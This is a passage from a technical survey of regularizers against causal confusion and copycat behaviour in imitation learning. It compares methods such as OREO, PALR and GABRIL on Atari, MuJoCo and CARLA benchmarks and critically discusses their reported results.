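The symmetry can break when the cause and the nuisance feature have different numbers of codes. If the cause has three codes and the nuisance feature has one, the nuisance feature appears alone in only 1/16 of the masks, while at least part of the cause appears without it in 7/16. This could help in a game where the nuisance feature is a single digit and the relevant objects have many codes. A nuisance feature with several codes, such as a detailed dashboard, would have the advantage instead.

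OREO also has a limit that doesn't depend on the number of codes. With unlimited data, a policy that can tell a hidden object from an absent one and give a separate answer for each pattern has the same best answer when both objects are visible as it would under plain cloning. The other three patterns have their own answers, so they don't affect this one. OREO can change behaviour only because real policies use the same weights for all patterns and learn from limited data, so the size of its effect has to be measured by experiment.

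### Pong with the score blanked out

The Pong experiment in which Park and colleagues blanked out the score shows how much performance cloning can lose even without an added digit. A game ends when one side has 21 points, so the result, the difference in points, ranges from −21 to 21. The figures are averages over four runs, with standard deviations.

| Screens in training | Tested with score visible | Tested with score blanked out |
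|---|---|---|
| Score visible | 3.1 ± 1.4 | −15.6 ± 9.2 |
| Score blanked out | 15.9 ± 0.4 | 16.6 ± 0.6 |

Without the score on the test screens, the first policy earned almost 19 fewer points, although its results varied a great deal between runs. It also played far worse than the second policy on the screens it had trained on. One likely reason is that the score in its own games soon differed from the scores in the expert's games.

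Blanking out the score is in effect a targeted regularizer that always hides the nuisance feature, but it requires someone to know which part of the screen to hide, whereas OREO is designed to work without that knowledge.

### Twenty-seven confounded games

For the main comparison, Park and colleagues used 27 Atari games and added the previous action to each frame as a white digit, as de Haan and colleagues had done. The policy received one frame at a time. The demonstrations came from a DQN agent, a program that learns by trial and error, and covered the last 20 or 50 playthroughs of its training. This gave about 24,000 to 170,000 frames per game. During testing, the digit showed the policy's own previous action.

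Human-normalized score makes results comparable across games. It is (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score), so random play gets 0% and a human reference player gets 100%. Each result below combines eight training runs, and each run's score is an average over 100 episodes.

| Method | What it does in training | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | No added regularizer | 73.2% | 44.1% |
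| Dropout | Hides single features | 79.0% | 47.4% |
| DropBlock | Hides blocks of features | 91.7% | 49.8% |
| Cutout | Hides a square of the image | 69.5% | 42.0% |
| RandomShift | Moves the image by a few pixels | 88.1% | 47.6% |
| CCIL | de Haan and colleagues' method, without its interventions | 71.7% | 36.2% |
| CRLR | Reweights examples to balance the features | −45.9% | −1.5% |
| OREO | Hides all cells with the same code | 105.6% | 51.2% |

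OREO had the best score on 15 of the 27 games and beat plain cloning on 25. It raised the score from 241.4 to 522.8 in Enduro, a racing game, and from 3.2 to 14.2 in Pong. On some other games, including BattleZone, the improvement was smaller than the variation between runs.

Object-level dropout scored lower than behavioral cloning on Asterix and Breakout. On Asterix, the score fell from 292.2 ± 168.4 to 180.8 ± 65.2, a difference well within the variation between runs. CRLR had the best Asterix score, exactly 650.0 in every run, but failed on most other games, so a high score on Asterix is weak evidence that a policy has learned the game. The drop on Breakout, from 5.7 ± 0.5 to 4.2 ± 1.6, is clearer.

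OREO does not typically play as well as a human. Its score is 51.2% or lower on half of the games, even though its mean is above 100%. The mean is 32.4 points higher than with cloning, but the median is only 7.1 points higher, because large gains on a few games raise the mean much more than the median. OREO's median is just 1.4 points higher than DropBlock's.

Less reliance on the digit probably doesn't explain the whole gain in the table, because RandomShift raises the mean by 14.9 points without hiding anything. All these regularizers probably also reduce ordinary overfitting. OREO also had the highest mean on the unmodified games, which fits either explanation.

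Park and colleagues mapped where the encoder's activations were largest in Enduro. With plain cloning, these were in a small area around the player's car and on the scoreboard. With OREO, they also covered the approaching cars. This fits the aim of making the policy use all objects, but a map of large activations doesn't show which of them determine the action. Setting the digit by hand and observing the policy's response would test that more directly.

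### Where the gain comes from

OREO adds both a pretrained encoder and object masks to plain cloning, so their effects need to be separated. To test the encoder without the masks, Park and colleagues trained policies on the VQ-VAE's features with the encoder fixed. On eight of the games, the mean score was 41.3%, compared with 70.8% for plain cloning. Adding dropout to the fixed features gave 45.7%, and adding DropBlock instead gave 53.0%, while OREO reached 100.1%. Park and colleagues explain that features learned for reconstructing images lack fine details that the policy needs.

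This rules out fixed VQ-VAE features as the source of the gain. It is weaker evidence against pretraining as the source, because OREO's encoder starts from the VQ-VAE's weights and then continues to learn. The training commands in the released code, *OREO* (2021), supply a pretrained VQ-VAE for OREO but not for plain cloning, dropout or DropBlock. Training a policy from the same starting weights without object masks would show how much of the 13.9-point lead over DropBlock comes from the masks.

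Park and colleagues tried drop probabilities p of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on eight games, and the score rose with each increase. The ratio of masks that show only the cause to masks that show both the cause and the nuisance feature is p/(1 − p), which rises from one third to three over that range. Of codebooks with 64, 128 and 512 codes, the one with 128 worked best. This is plausibly because a small codebook gives the cause and the nuisance feature the same code, so they always disappear together, while a large one splits an object into parts that disappear separately.

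The main results use the defaults from earlier work, p = 0.5 and 512 codes, for every game. These settings were not tuned on the test games, and better ones would probably improve the results. But better settings would be hard to choose from recordings alone. In confounded Pong, for example, accuracy on five held-out demonstrations did not track the cloned policy's game score during training.

OREO also needs enough images to learn useful codes. Park and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations from 5 to 50 on eight games, with four runs each. OREO beat plain cloning at every size, and it beat dropout and DropBlock at all but the smallest. They attribute the exception to the VQ-VAE, whose training can be unstable with so little data.

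Park et al. also gave the policy four consecutive frames and hid each chosen code in all of them. Their appendix reports a mean of 62.3% for cloning, 71.0% for dropout, 68.8% for DropBlock and 87.4% for OREO. On the same eight games with a single frame, cloning had 70.8% and OREO 100.1%, so both did worse with more information about the past. Hiding the digit in every frame can't remove every trace of the previous action, because the movement of the player's own paddle or car between frames also reveals it. The comparison is approximate because the single-frame results come from eight runs and the four-frame results from four.

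Park and colleagues also compared OREO with GAIL and DRIL, two methods that learn a reward function from the demonstrations and then train a policy by trial and error. Both methods practiced for 20 million steps in each of six confounded games, but OREO scored higher on most of them without any practice. GAIL was a weak baseline, with almost no success on most games, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that both methods might outperform OREO with more practice. Using OREO for the cloned policies inside DRIL also made learning faster in CrazyClimber and Pong.

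### Driving in a simulator

Because Atari screens are simple and the white digit is artificial, Park and colleagues also trained policies on 150 demonstrations from CARLA, a driving simulator, using daytime colour images of 200 by 88 pixels. Each task had 25 routes. The table gives the percentage of successful drives over four runs.

| Method | Straight road | One turn | Navigation | Navigation with moving obstacles |
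|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 75.0 ± 1.7 | 43.0 ± 9.1 | 16.9 ± 7.6 | 18.0 ± 4.5 |
| Dropout | 82.0 ± 8.3 | 59.0 ± 3.3 | 30.4 ± 10.7 | 26.0 ± 6.0 |
| DropBlock | 74.0 ± 3.5 | 53.0 ± 5.2 | 21.7 ± 9.2 | 19.0 ± 5.2 |
| OREO | 87.0 ± 4.4 | 70.0 ± 7.2 | 35.7 ± 10.2 | 30.0 ± 4.5 |

OREO did best on all four tasks and raised the navigation success rate from 16.9% to 35.7%. It still failed on almost two thirds of the navigation drives. Its lead over ordinary dropout is clearest on routes with one turn, but in both kinds of navigation the lead is smaller than the variation between runs.

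Dropout beat DropBlock on every driving task, but DropBlock had the higher average in the games. The driving images had no added nuisance feature, and the experiment did not identify one that the cloned policy relied on. OREO therefore helps a policy drive in a more complex scene, but it is unclear how much of that help comes from reducing causal confusion. Park and colleagues describe the test as a real-world application, though it took place in a simulator.

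### Why compression keeps the nuisance feature

A different idea would be to discard information the policy doesn't need. DropBottleneck, a method of this kind, learns to drop the parts of an input that are redundant for predicting a chosen target.

In their appendix, Park and colleagues argue that this method can't solve causal confusion when the target is the expert's action. The nuisance feature also predicts that action, often very well, so the method has no basis for dropping it. In the steering example, a method limited to one input would keep the dial, because it is the better predictor.

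Park et al. tested two versions of DropBottleneck on four confounded games, one with the expert's action as the target and the other with the next screen. They ran DropBottleneck four times per game and the other methods eight times.

| Game | Behavioural cloning | DropBottleneck, target: action | DropBottleneck, target: next screen | OREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 954.1 | 994.5 | 896.4 | 1056.2 |
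| CrazyClimber | 45,372.9 | 60,996.8 | 60,111.5 | 55,523.4 |
| KungFuMaster | 15,074.8 | 15,139.5 | 15,014.3 | 18,065.6 |
| Pong | 3.2 | 8.2 | 3.5 | 14.2 |

When trained with the action as the target, DropBottleneck barely improved on cloning in Alien and KungFuMaster, as expected. It helped in Pong, but less than ordinary dropout, which scored 10.2. In CrazyClimber, both versions of DropBottleneck had higher averages than OREO, but the order is uncertain because the standard deviations were several thousand points. Park and colleagues also tried two compression strengths for DropBottleneck and used the better one, an advantage OREO did not have.

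The argument about compression partly applies to OREO, because a feature that predicts the expert's action is useful to an OREO policy whether or not it causes that action. But compression can discard a cause that the nuisance feature makes redundant, while OREO keeps creating training examples in which the nuisance feature is missing.

### The stated limits

Park and colleagues note that OREO works only on images, because it needs patches to group into objects. It can't be applied to a policy that receives a short list of measurements, such as the position and speed in MountainCar.

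The second limitation is that OREO doesn't infer which objects are causes. Park and colleagues argue that finding separate variables in raw images and working out their causal relations is still an open problem, and that encouraging the policy to use every object is reasonable in the meantime. Those objects include the scoreboard and the white digit, so OREO spreads the policy's reliance across more objects but still lets it rely on these two. Banayeeanzade and colleagues later improved on OREO alone by combining it with a penalty based on where a human player looks, which supplies some of the missing information about causes.

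## Can a regularizer remove a nuisance feature that is known in advance?

Unlike OREO, a regularizer for the copycat problem can target a specific feature, because the engineer knows before training that the nuisance feature is the agent's own previous action. Deleting that feature is harder because it is rarely a separate input like the dial in the steering example. A policy that receives several recent frames can infer its last action from the movement between them, and that movement also contains information needed for driving, such as the speed of the car in front.

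### Repeating the last action

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* illustrates the problem with a car waiting at a red light. If 0 stands for braking and 1 for pressing the throttle, the expert's recorded actions are 0, 0, …, 0, 1, …, 1. The rule "repeat the last action" is right at every step except the one where the expert switches from braking to throttle. A car that follows this rule begins with its brake on, so it keeps braking and never moves.

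Wen and colleagues expect copying when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and can be recovered from the observation history. They tested this on six simulated robots from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They removed velocities from the observations, so a policy needs at least two frames to tell how fast a joint is moving. They trained a policy on two-frame histories, ran it, and then trained a small second network to predict each of its actions from the previous nine.

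On held-out runs of Hopper, the one-legged robot, this network's mean squared error was 8.60 × 10⁻³ in predicting the expert's actions and 1.07 × 10⁻³ in predicting the cloned policy's. The clone's actions were much easier to predict from its earlier actions than the expert's were, and the same was true on all six tasks. The clone tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward on tasks where this gap was wider.

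Predictability is a symptom that other faults can also produce. Some cloned HalfCheetah robots never moved from rest, and a motionless robot is easy to predict whatever the cause. The recorded fall of a two-legged Walker2d robot gives more specific evidence of what went wrong, because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent.

### Hiding the previous action

Wen and colleagues split the policy into an encoder E, which turns the recent frames into an embedding e_t (a list of numbers), and a decoder F, which turns the embedding into an action. They train a third network D, the adversary, to recover the previous action a_{t−1} from the embedding. They train the encoder so that D fails but F can still predict the current action a_t.

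The simplest such regularizer would remove all information about the previous action from the embedding. This would destroy the policy, because the encoder would have to remove the correct current action too. In the brake recording from the first section, the two actions differ in only two of the 600 frames each minute, so an embedding that held only the correct current action would still reveal the previous action in the other 598.

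Wen and colleagues therefore give the adversary, D, the current action a_t as an extra input. D can then use a_t to predict a_{t−1} whatever the encoder removes, so training discourages only the information about a_{t−1} that the embedding adds to a_t. In the brake recording, the previous action carries 0.286 bits of information, of which it shares 0.258 with the current action. The conditioned adversary can remove at most the remaining 0.028 bits, about a tenth, and is designed to leave the rest.

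That tenth comes from the two frames a minute in which copying gives the wrong answer, so it is the right part to remove. But these frames are so rare that only about one in five random batches of 64 frames, the size Wen and colleagues used, would contain one. Robot joints change their commands more continuously than a brake pedal does, so many more steps carry the signal in MuJoCo.

The full objective is

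min over E and F, max over D: 𝔼[ ℓ(F(e_t), a_t) + λ · KL(p_E(e_t) ‖ N(0, I)) − α · ℓ(D(μ_t, a_t), a_{t−1}) ]

where ℓ is a regression loss such as the squared error. The first term is ordinary cloning. In the last term, D lowers its own error and E raises it, with α = 2 setting the strength.

The middle term is an information bottleneck. The encoder outputs the mean μ_t and the spread of a normal distribution, and the decoder receives a random draw e_t from it. The KL divergence measures how far this distribution departs from a standard normal, which is the same for every observation, so the term penalizes any information about the observation that the encoder passes on. The bottleneck can suppress nuisance information other than the previous action, but as a uniform regularizer it also penalizes useful information.

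Wen and colleagues checked the adversary's effect in Hopper by training a new network to predict the previous action from the embedding and the current action. Its error was 0.38 × 10⁻³ with the history clone's embedding and 5.97 × 10⁻³ with the embedding trained against the conditioned adversary. Predicting from the current action alone gave an error of 5.00 × 10⁻³, so the second embedding added no measurable information about the previous action.

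The adversary made the policy less accurate. On held-out demonstrations, the error in predicting the next action rose from 0.89 × 10⁻³ for the history clone to 9.48 × 10⁻³ with an adversary conditioned on the current action. With an adversary that did not see the current action, the error rose to 14.62 × 10⁻³. The conditioning is meant to limit this loss of useful information.

### What the adversary achieved

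The table gives the reward per episode, averaged over five training runs. The last column shows the share of the reward gap between the two-frame clone and the expert that the regularized policy closed.

| Task | Clone, one frame | Clone, two frames | Adversary and bottleneck | Expert | Gap covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1300 ± 148 | 1750 ± 146 | 2150 ± 34 | 2348 ± 5 | 67% |
| Hopper | 275 ± 40 | 293 ± 83 | 1086 ± 262 | 1780 ± 0 | 53% |
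| Humanoid | 587 ± 58 | 565 ± 80 | 671 ± 61 | 4963 ± 47 | 2% |
| Reacher | −79 ± 5 | −64 ± 4 | −54 ± 4 | −10 ± 0 | 19% |
| Walker2d | 363 ± 86 | 592 ± 124 | 1296 ± 288 | 2428 ± 2 | 38% |
| HalfCheetah | −38 ± 36 | 820 ± 60 | 1250 ± 42 | 1336 ± 4 | 83% |

The second frame helped the plain clone on five of the six tasks, and the drop on Humanoid is well within the variation between runs. So history is not harmful in itself here, but copying keeps the clone from benefiting fully from it.

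Copying doesn't account for all of the remaining gap either. Wen and colleagues also ran DAgger, an algorithm that queries the expert about what to do in situations the learner gets into. On Humanoid it reached only 812 after 500,000 queries, so something else must limit the policies there. On Walker2d it reached 2170 after 1,000 queries, which suggests that a much better policy than the regularized one was possible.

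The bottleneck accounts for part of the improvement. On HalfCheetah, the bottleneck alone and the conditioned adversary alone each scored 1260, as good as the two together. On Hopper, they scored 473 and 683 respectively, compared with 1086 together. Conditioning the adversary helps a great deal on some tasks and not at all on others. Without conditioning, the full method's score fell to 322 on Hopper and 1629 on Ant, below the plain two-frame clone, but on Walker2d it was 1310, about the same as with conditioning.

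The regularized policies were also less predictable from their own past. In Hopper, the prediction error roughly doubled, from 1.07 × 10⁻³ to 2.26 × 10⁻³, but was still only about a quarter of the expert's. In Walker2d and Reacher it exceeded the expert's, so the penalty does not guarantee a match with the expert. These results are all for policies whose inputs are short lists of joint positions. Wen and colleagues report that their improvement on images was not yet significant.

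### Dropping, splitting and penalizing the history

An older remedy is to hide the history at random during training. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale used it in 2018 for a driving policy called ChauffeurNet. According to *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025), they dropped the car's past positions in half of the training examples so that the network had to learn from other cues. This is the same idea as masking the dial half the time in the steering example.

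Wen and colleagues tried a version of ChauffeurNet's method on the MuJoCo robots. It scored 283 on Walker2d and 830 on Ant, below even the one-frame clone, and beat the two-frame clone only on Humanoid, by a negligible 12 points. They attribute this to the nuisance feature, which was a single input in ChauffeurNet but here is a function of many joint positions that also carry information about the missing velocities. However, the comparison is not quite a test of the original method, because they describe their version as a dropout layer on the past observations, which may leave part of the history visible, while ChauffeurNet removed it entirely.

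Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, changed what the policy learns from the history. One part of the network takes past frames and predicts the residual, the difference between the current action and the previous one. A second part takes only the present frame and the first part's internal features, and outputs the action. Training doesn't use the second part's errors to update the first, so learning to predict the action can't make the first part encode the previous action again. At the red light, the residual is zero until the light changes. Knowing the previous action therefore does little to help predict the residual, and the first part can improve only by learning what predicts a change.

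Seo, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *Regularized Behavior Cloning for Blocking the Leakage of Past Action Information*, returned to the idea of a penalty and stated its goal exactly. If φ_t is the policy's internal representation of the history, the condition is

φ_t ⊥ a_{t−1} | a_t

which means that once the expert's current action is known, the representation says nothing more about the previous one. They prove that the policy's action then meets the same condition. Penalizing the action directly would be riskier, since a constant policy meets this condition just as it meets the definition of robustness. In their tests, the direct penalty did worse on six of eight settings.

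The adversary of Wen and colleagues aims at this condition too. Seo and colleagues point out its weakness: D's success gives only a lower bound on how much the representation leaks. If D is poorly trained, the leak looks small and the encoder is under little pressure to close it. Their own method, Past Action Leakage Regularization (PALR), needs no adversary. It adds α times the average of

‖ μ(φ_t, a_{t−1} | a_t) − μ(φ_t | a_t) ⊗ μ(a_{t−1} | a_t) ‖²

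to the cloning loss. Here μ summarizes a whole probability distribution, built from a kernel, a function that scores how similar two samples are. The first summary describes how the representation and the previous action occur together, and the product describes how they would occur together if they were independent. With a suitable kernel, the average is zero only when the condition holds, and a closed formula estimates it from each batch of data.

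Seo and colleagues tested PALR on four MuJoCo robots, again without velocities, and on lane keeping in the CARLA driving simulator. Scores run from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for the expert and are averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Frames | Plain cloning | Adversary (Wen et al.) | Residual prediction (Chuang et al.) | PALR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2 | 32.5 | 31.9 | 20.2 | 42.0 |
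| Hopper | 4 | 47.7 | 36.9 | 32.6 | 58.4 |
| Walker2d | 2 | 53.0 | 63.1 | 15.8 | 79.8 |
| Walker2d | 4 | 63.2 | 81.9 | 25.4 | 83.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 2 | 74.1 | 78.2 | 63.9 | 86.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | 68.4 | 69.9 | 59.0 | 79.1 |
| Ant | 2 | 56.3 | 51.1 | 44.1 | 59.6 |
| Ant | 4 | 64.4 | 57.7 | 48.6 | 64.6 |
| CARLA lane | 3 | 52.5 | 57.1 | 25.3 | 72.9 |

PALR had the highest average in every row, although on Ant its lead over plain cloning was within the error. The mean across the nine rows rose from 56.9 for cloning to 69.6 for PALR, closing a little under a third of the gap to the expert.

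The two older methods look much weaker here than in the original papers. The adversary, which nearly quadrupled the Hopper reward for Wen and colleagues, gave no improvement on Hopper, and residual action prediction fell below plain cloning in every row. The developers of a rival method ran these re-tests, using different demonstrations, a different bottleneck strength and small networks. Chuang and colleagues designed residual action prediction for images, while eight of the nine rows use joint positions and the CARLA row uses features from a fixed, pretrained image network. The poor results still suggest that the gains depend on the set-up. In four-frame Hopper, the kernel measure of leakage hardly fell during the adversary's training, which is direct evidence of what went wrong.

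Seo and colleagues chose PALR's regularization strength, α, for each task by running the trained policies and keeping the value with the best score. When they raised α from 1 to 1,000,000 on Walker2d, the leak kept shrinking, but the value with the smallest leak did not have the best score. Knowing the nuisance feature in advance is therefore not enough to determine how strongly to regularize against it. As with dropout, the best value can't be found from recordings alone, a problem Seo and colleagues leave open.

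### A driving test with new destinations

Copying is hard to detect in ordinary driving data because what a car does next depends heavily on what it was just doing. Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark to weaken this dependence. They took 3,888 recorded scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, kept the first second of each, and searched the map for other places the car could have gone by changing lane, turning or going straight. This gave 9,096 cases in which the same history can precede different destinations. A simulator runs each case in closed loop, so the policy's actions affect its later inputs.

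The policy they tested, MTR, is a transformer trained on human driving, and it proposes six paths at a time. It reached the recorded destination in 51.0% of the original scenes. With the new destinations, it succeeded 20.6% of the time when it followed its most probable path, and 30.8% when the simulator picked the path that ended nearest the goal.

The large fall is weak evidence of copying. MTR doesn't receive the destination as an input, so it could predict the wrong route even if it weren't copying. Picking the nearest of its six paths only partly corrects for this, since all six may lead elsewhere. The new routes may also be harder, and there are no human drives along them for comparison. A test that isolates copying would keep the scene and the destination fixed and change the history.

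Zhou and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a second policy on MTR's features. It reached 49.6% of the new destinations, but it also received the destination as an input, so the gain may not come from less copying. The collision rate rose from 15.6% to 22.3%, and the off-road rate rose from 8.9% to 26.8%. Zhou and colleagues did not test PALR or any other copycat regularizer, so we don't know how well these penalties work on the benchmark.

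### Policies that use the past too little

All these methods assume that a cloned policy relies too much on its previous actions. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, found signs that diffusion policies, which are now common in robotics, rely on them too little. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and removes noise in steps to produce a short sequence of actions. Unlike a regression policy, which outputs one best guess, it can represent several ways of doing a task.

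Torne and colleagues adapted the predictability test. They trained a small network to predict each action from the previous one, then divided its error on the expert's runs by its error on the policy's runs. A ratio above 1 means the policy's actions are more predictable than the expert's, as a copycat's would be. On three simulated robot-arm tasks, regression policies scored above 1, consistent with Wen and colleagues' results. Diffusion policies scored roughly 0.01 to 0.1.

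Their remedy, past-token prediction, makes the policy predict its past actions as well as its future ones, so it has to retain information about the past actions. This is nearly the reverse of PALR. As the policy predicted more of its past, the ratio moved towards 1 and the success rate rose. On four real-robot tasks that require memory, such as counting two scoops, the policy with past-token prediction had an average success rate of 70%, compared with 15% for a policy without history. A policy with history but without past-token prediction almost never succeeded on three of those tasks.

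A low ratio doesn't prove that a policy neglects its history, because a policy that moved at random would also score close to zero. Diffusion policies sample their actions, and jumps between consecutive sampled sequences would lower the ratio even if the network made heavy use of past frames. The success rates are better evidence that something was missing, but they don't show that past-token prediction is the fix.

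Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* by training close to 200 policies. Predicting past actions, which was already part of the original diffusion policy, brought no clear benefit by itself. It helped on two tasks with the usual amount of data but made little difference with half as much. Torne and colleagues had also trained the image encoder on short histories and then frozen it to save memory. Agarwal and colleagues found that the freezing itself contributed to success on all but one task. Torne and colleagues' network design did badly with long histories, while another design did much better with no special remedy. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

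Agarwal and colleagues' experiments also showed the pattern that first made researchers suspect causal confusion. On a task of fitting a square nut onto a peg, with 50 demonstrations and one common network design, longer histories lowered the error on held-out demonstrations but also lowered the success rate. They attribute this to overfitting and distribution shift, and say that rigorous work on causal confusion in diffusion policies has yet to be done.

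More data narrowed the gap between policies with short and long histories. With little data, varying the history length during training, a method related to ChauffeurNet's dropout, brought long-history policies up to the level of short-history ones on three tasks. In that setting, predicting only a few past actions worked better than predicting all of them.

Copying is the more likely fault when a regression policy is trained on few demonstrations and the last frame or two contain nearly everything it needs. A penalty like PALR suits that case. But if a robot has to put a block back where it came from, the past helps determine the right action, and hiding the history removes information that the present frame can't supply. Diffusion policies may have either fault, and predictability alone can't distinguish the two. A more direct test would replace the past frames with frames from another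 run, keep the present frame the same, and measure how much the action changes.

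## Can human attention or varied training environments show a regularizer what to suppress?

Most nuisance features are harder to name in advance than the previous action, because nobody can list every scoreboard, shadow and bowl that happens to accompany the right action in a set of demonstrations. But the demonstrator knows roughly what they were attending to, and comparing recordings made under different conditions may show which correlations hold only in some of them. Researchers have built regularizers that use each of these sources of information.

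### Turning gaze into a penalty

GABRIL, the method of Banayeeanzade and colleagues, records where an expert looks while playing a game or driving. An eye tracker supplies one point (x, y) per frame. The method places a blurred spot, a two-dimensional normal distribution, on that point and adds fainter and slightly wider spots for the frames just before and after:

ḡᵢ = Σⱼ α^|j| · N([xᵢ₊ⱼ, yᵢ₊ⱼ], γ²β^(−2|j|) I), with j running from −k to k

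With the Atari settings, α = 0.7 and β = 0.99, a spot from three frames away has about a third of the weight of the current frame's spot and is 3% wider. Rescaling ḡ to lie between 0 and 1 gives the gaze mask g. The mask is bright where the person looked for a long time and almost blank where their eyes passed quickly. Future frames can contribute because the mask is used only during training, and people often look at an object shortly before it matters.

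The policy consists of an encoder ψ, which turns the image o into a grid of activations, and a network f, which turns the activations into an action. A fixed calculation φ reduces the activations to one picture by taking absolute values, averaging over the channels, applying a softmax and enlarging the result to the size of the image. The full loss is

L = L_BC + λ · (1/NM) Σ ‖φ(ψ(oᵢ)) − gᵢ‖²

where L_BC is the cloning loss, N the number of frames and M the number of pixels in a mask. The second term pulls the encoder's activity towards the places where the expert looked and away from the rest of the screen.

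Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that a policy of this form is robust to nuisance features under two assumptions. First, the expert's gaze must not respond to nuisance features, so that P(g | do(s, t)) = P(g | do(s, t′)). Second, φ must reproduce the gaze exactly and be invertible, so that one could recover the encoder's whole output from the mask. The action is then f(φ⁻¹(g)), which depends only on the gaze. Since changing a nuisance feature doesn't change the gaze, it doesn't change the action either.

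They also say that neither assumption holds in practice. Experts do get distracted, and an invertible φ would make for a poor policy. A driver may look at a traffic light the same way whether it is red or green, so a policy given only the gaze mask couldn't tell the two apart. The encoder has to carry more information than the gaze, and the proof doesn't cover that extra information.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues use a φ that averages over the channels, so it is far from invertible. It constrains where the activity is but not what it represents, so a nuisance feature isn't penalized if it is somewhere the expert looks. The player's own paddle is probably one such feature, since its movement reveals the previous action. They acknowledge that their method isn't designed for the copycat problem.

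### Fifteen confounded games

For the main test, people played 15 Atari games for a total of 1,160 minutes. The confounded versions again show the previous action on the screen. Each method trained eight policies per game. The table gives each method's gain over cloning across the 15 games, calculated as (method's score − cloning score) / cloning score.

| Method | How it uses gaze | Mean gain | Median gain |
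|---|---|---|---|
| ViSaRL | Adds the mask to the input image | −1.4% | −0.3% |
| Contrastive | Compares images with relevant or irrelevant parts blurred | 0.6% | −0.3% |
| CGL | Penalizes ignoring places the person looked at | 0.8% | −1.3% |
| AGIL | Adds a second pathway that sees the masked image | 8.0% | 7.2% |
| OREO | Not at all | 11.3% | 7.0% |
| GRIL | Predicts the gaze point along with the action | 12.8% | 8.6% |
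| Gaze-modulated dropout | Adjusts drop probabilities by gaze | 17.9% | 15.8% |
| GABRIL | Penalizes activity away from the gaze | 27.1% | 21.5% |
| OREO + GABRIL | Both | 29.3% | 25.4% |
| Gaze-modulated dropout + GABRIL | Both | 32.7% | 27.0% |

OREO beat four of the gaze methods without using gaze data, so having such data is not enough. GABRIL matched or beat cloning on 14 games and fell negligibly short on RoadRunner. OREO scored below cloning on four games, including Breakout, where Park and colleagues had also found a drop.

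Gaze-modulated dropout, a method from 2019, gave much less consistent results. It raised the RoadRunner score from 9,177 to 15,600 but lowered Phoenix from 1,638 to 992 and DemonAttack from 263 to 182. Adding GABRIL's penalty raised Phoenix to 2,080 and DemonAttack to 313, and lowered the RoadRunner score only slightly. Unlike GABRIL, gaze-modulated dropout also needs gaze information when the policy is in use.

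The added indicator suits gaze methods unusually well because players have no need to look at it. Banayeeanzade and colleagues describe adding it to the training images, and if the players never saw it, their gaze could not have responded to it. The first assumption would then hold for this nuisance feature by construction. A flashing dashboard light, by contrast, might well draw a driver's eye. Ignoring the indicator also does not account for the whole 27.1% gain, since GABRIL gained 13.0% on the unmodified games.

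The driving test used the CARLA simulator, with 20 demonstrations for each of ten tasks that seemed especially prone to causal confusion. GABRIL improved on cloning's driving score by 8.2% on routes from the demonstrations and by 8.5% on routes with new combinations of weather and light. It also did better than the other gaze methods tested. OREO was left out of the comparison because it trained too slowly. Each method was trained only once, so differences of this size could partly be due to chance.

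GABRIL may need less gaze data than these totals suggest. In two Atari games, it still performed reasonably well with only 20% of the gaze data.

### Markers and spoken descriptions

In *CIVIL*, the teacher explicitly indicates what matters by sticking small printed markers on the relevant objects, so a camera can read their positions, and by describing the task aloud ("pick up the cup"). A segmentation model finds the named objects in each image, and the method blacks out everything outside their boxes.

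Training has two phases. First, an encoder f and a policy learn from the blacked-out images, and part of the encoder's output has to match the marker positions. The robot won't have markers or boxes when it works alone, so the second phase trains a new encoder c to produce the same features from the full images. It minimizes

Σ ‖f(x, y′) − c(x, y)‖²

where y is the full image, y′ the blacked-out one and x the state of the robot's joints.

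The nuisance feature can return in the second phase. If a bowl stood beside the cup in every demonstration, an encoder that infers the cup's position from the bowl can reproduce the features just as well. The best protection is play data, *CIVIL*'s term for images of new arrangements that have positions and descriptions but no demonstrated actions. Moving the cup away from the bowl in these images breaks the correlation, much as an intervention would, and takes less work than recording a new demonstration. *CIVIL* treats collecting play data as optional.

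Play data also makes the results harder to interpret. In one simulated task, the demonstrations placed a red block only on the left or right of a table. With 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always picked up the block from the centre, while every other method succeeded less than 20% of the time. But CIVIL had also trained on play data, which consisted of randomly arranged scenes labelled with the block's position, and plain cloning never saw these scenes. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the human guidance and the extra images. The experimenters collected no play data for a task in which the robot opened a drawer or a sliding door depending on a light bulb, and plain cloning did surprisingly well on that task.

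The tests on a real robot arm deliberately included nuisance features. For example, a yellow cup always stood behind the red button during training, but not during testing. CIVIL had a higher success rate on all four tasks than two other methods that use human or language guidance. The comparison did not include plain behavior cloning.

In a user study comparing CIVIL with behavior cloning, ten participants had five minutes to teach each method. They managed about 11 plain demonstrations for cloning, or about nine with the markers and speech that CIVIL uses. Policies trained on seven minutes of the pooled data succeeded more than 77% of the time with CIVIL and about 40% with cloning. Markers are evidently worth the extra time, but this isn't strong evidence about causal confusion. The clutter on the table was placed at random, with no spurious cue added deliberately, and much of the gap came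 from picking up a cup that always started in the same place. Cloning failed at this in 48% of tests and CIVIL in 15%, a difference that could be explained by better precision from the marker readings.

*CIVIL* acknowledges that people can also forget an essential object or name an irrelevant one. In the steering example, the training error barely revealed such a mistake.

### Two cars with different dials

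Varied recordings can expose a nuisance feature without anyone identifying it. Suppose the steering demonstrations come from two cars with identical cameras but different dials, whose noise variances are 0.05 and 0.15. The dial's noise variance averages 0.1 across the pooled data, so least squares gives the same weights as before. Fitting each car separately gives the dial a different weight in each, but the best weight for a policy that uses only the camera is 0.5 in both.

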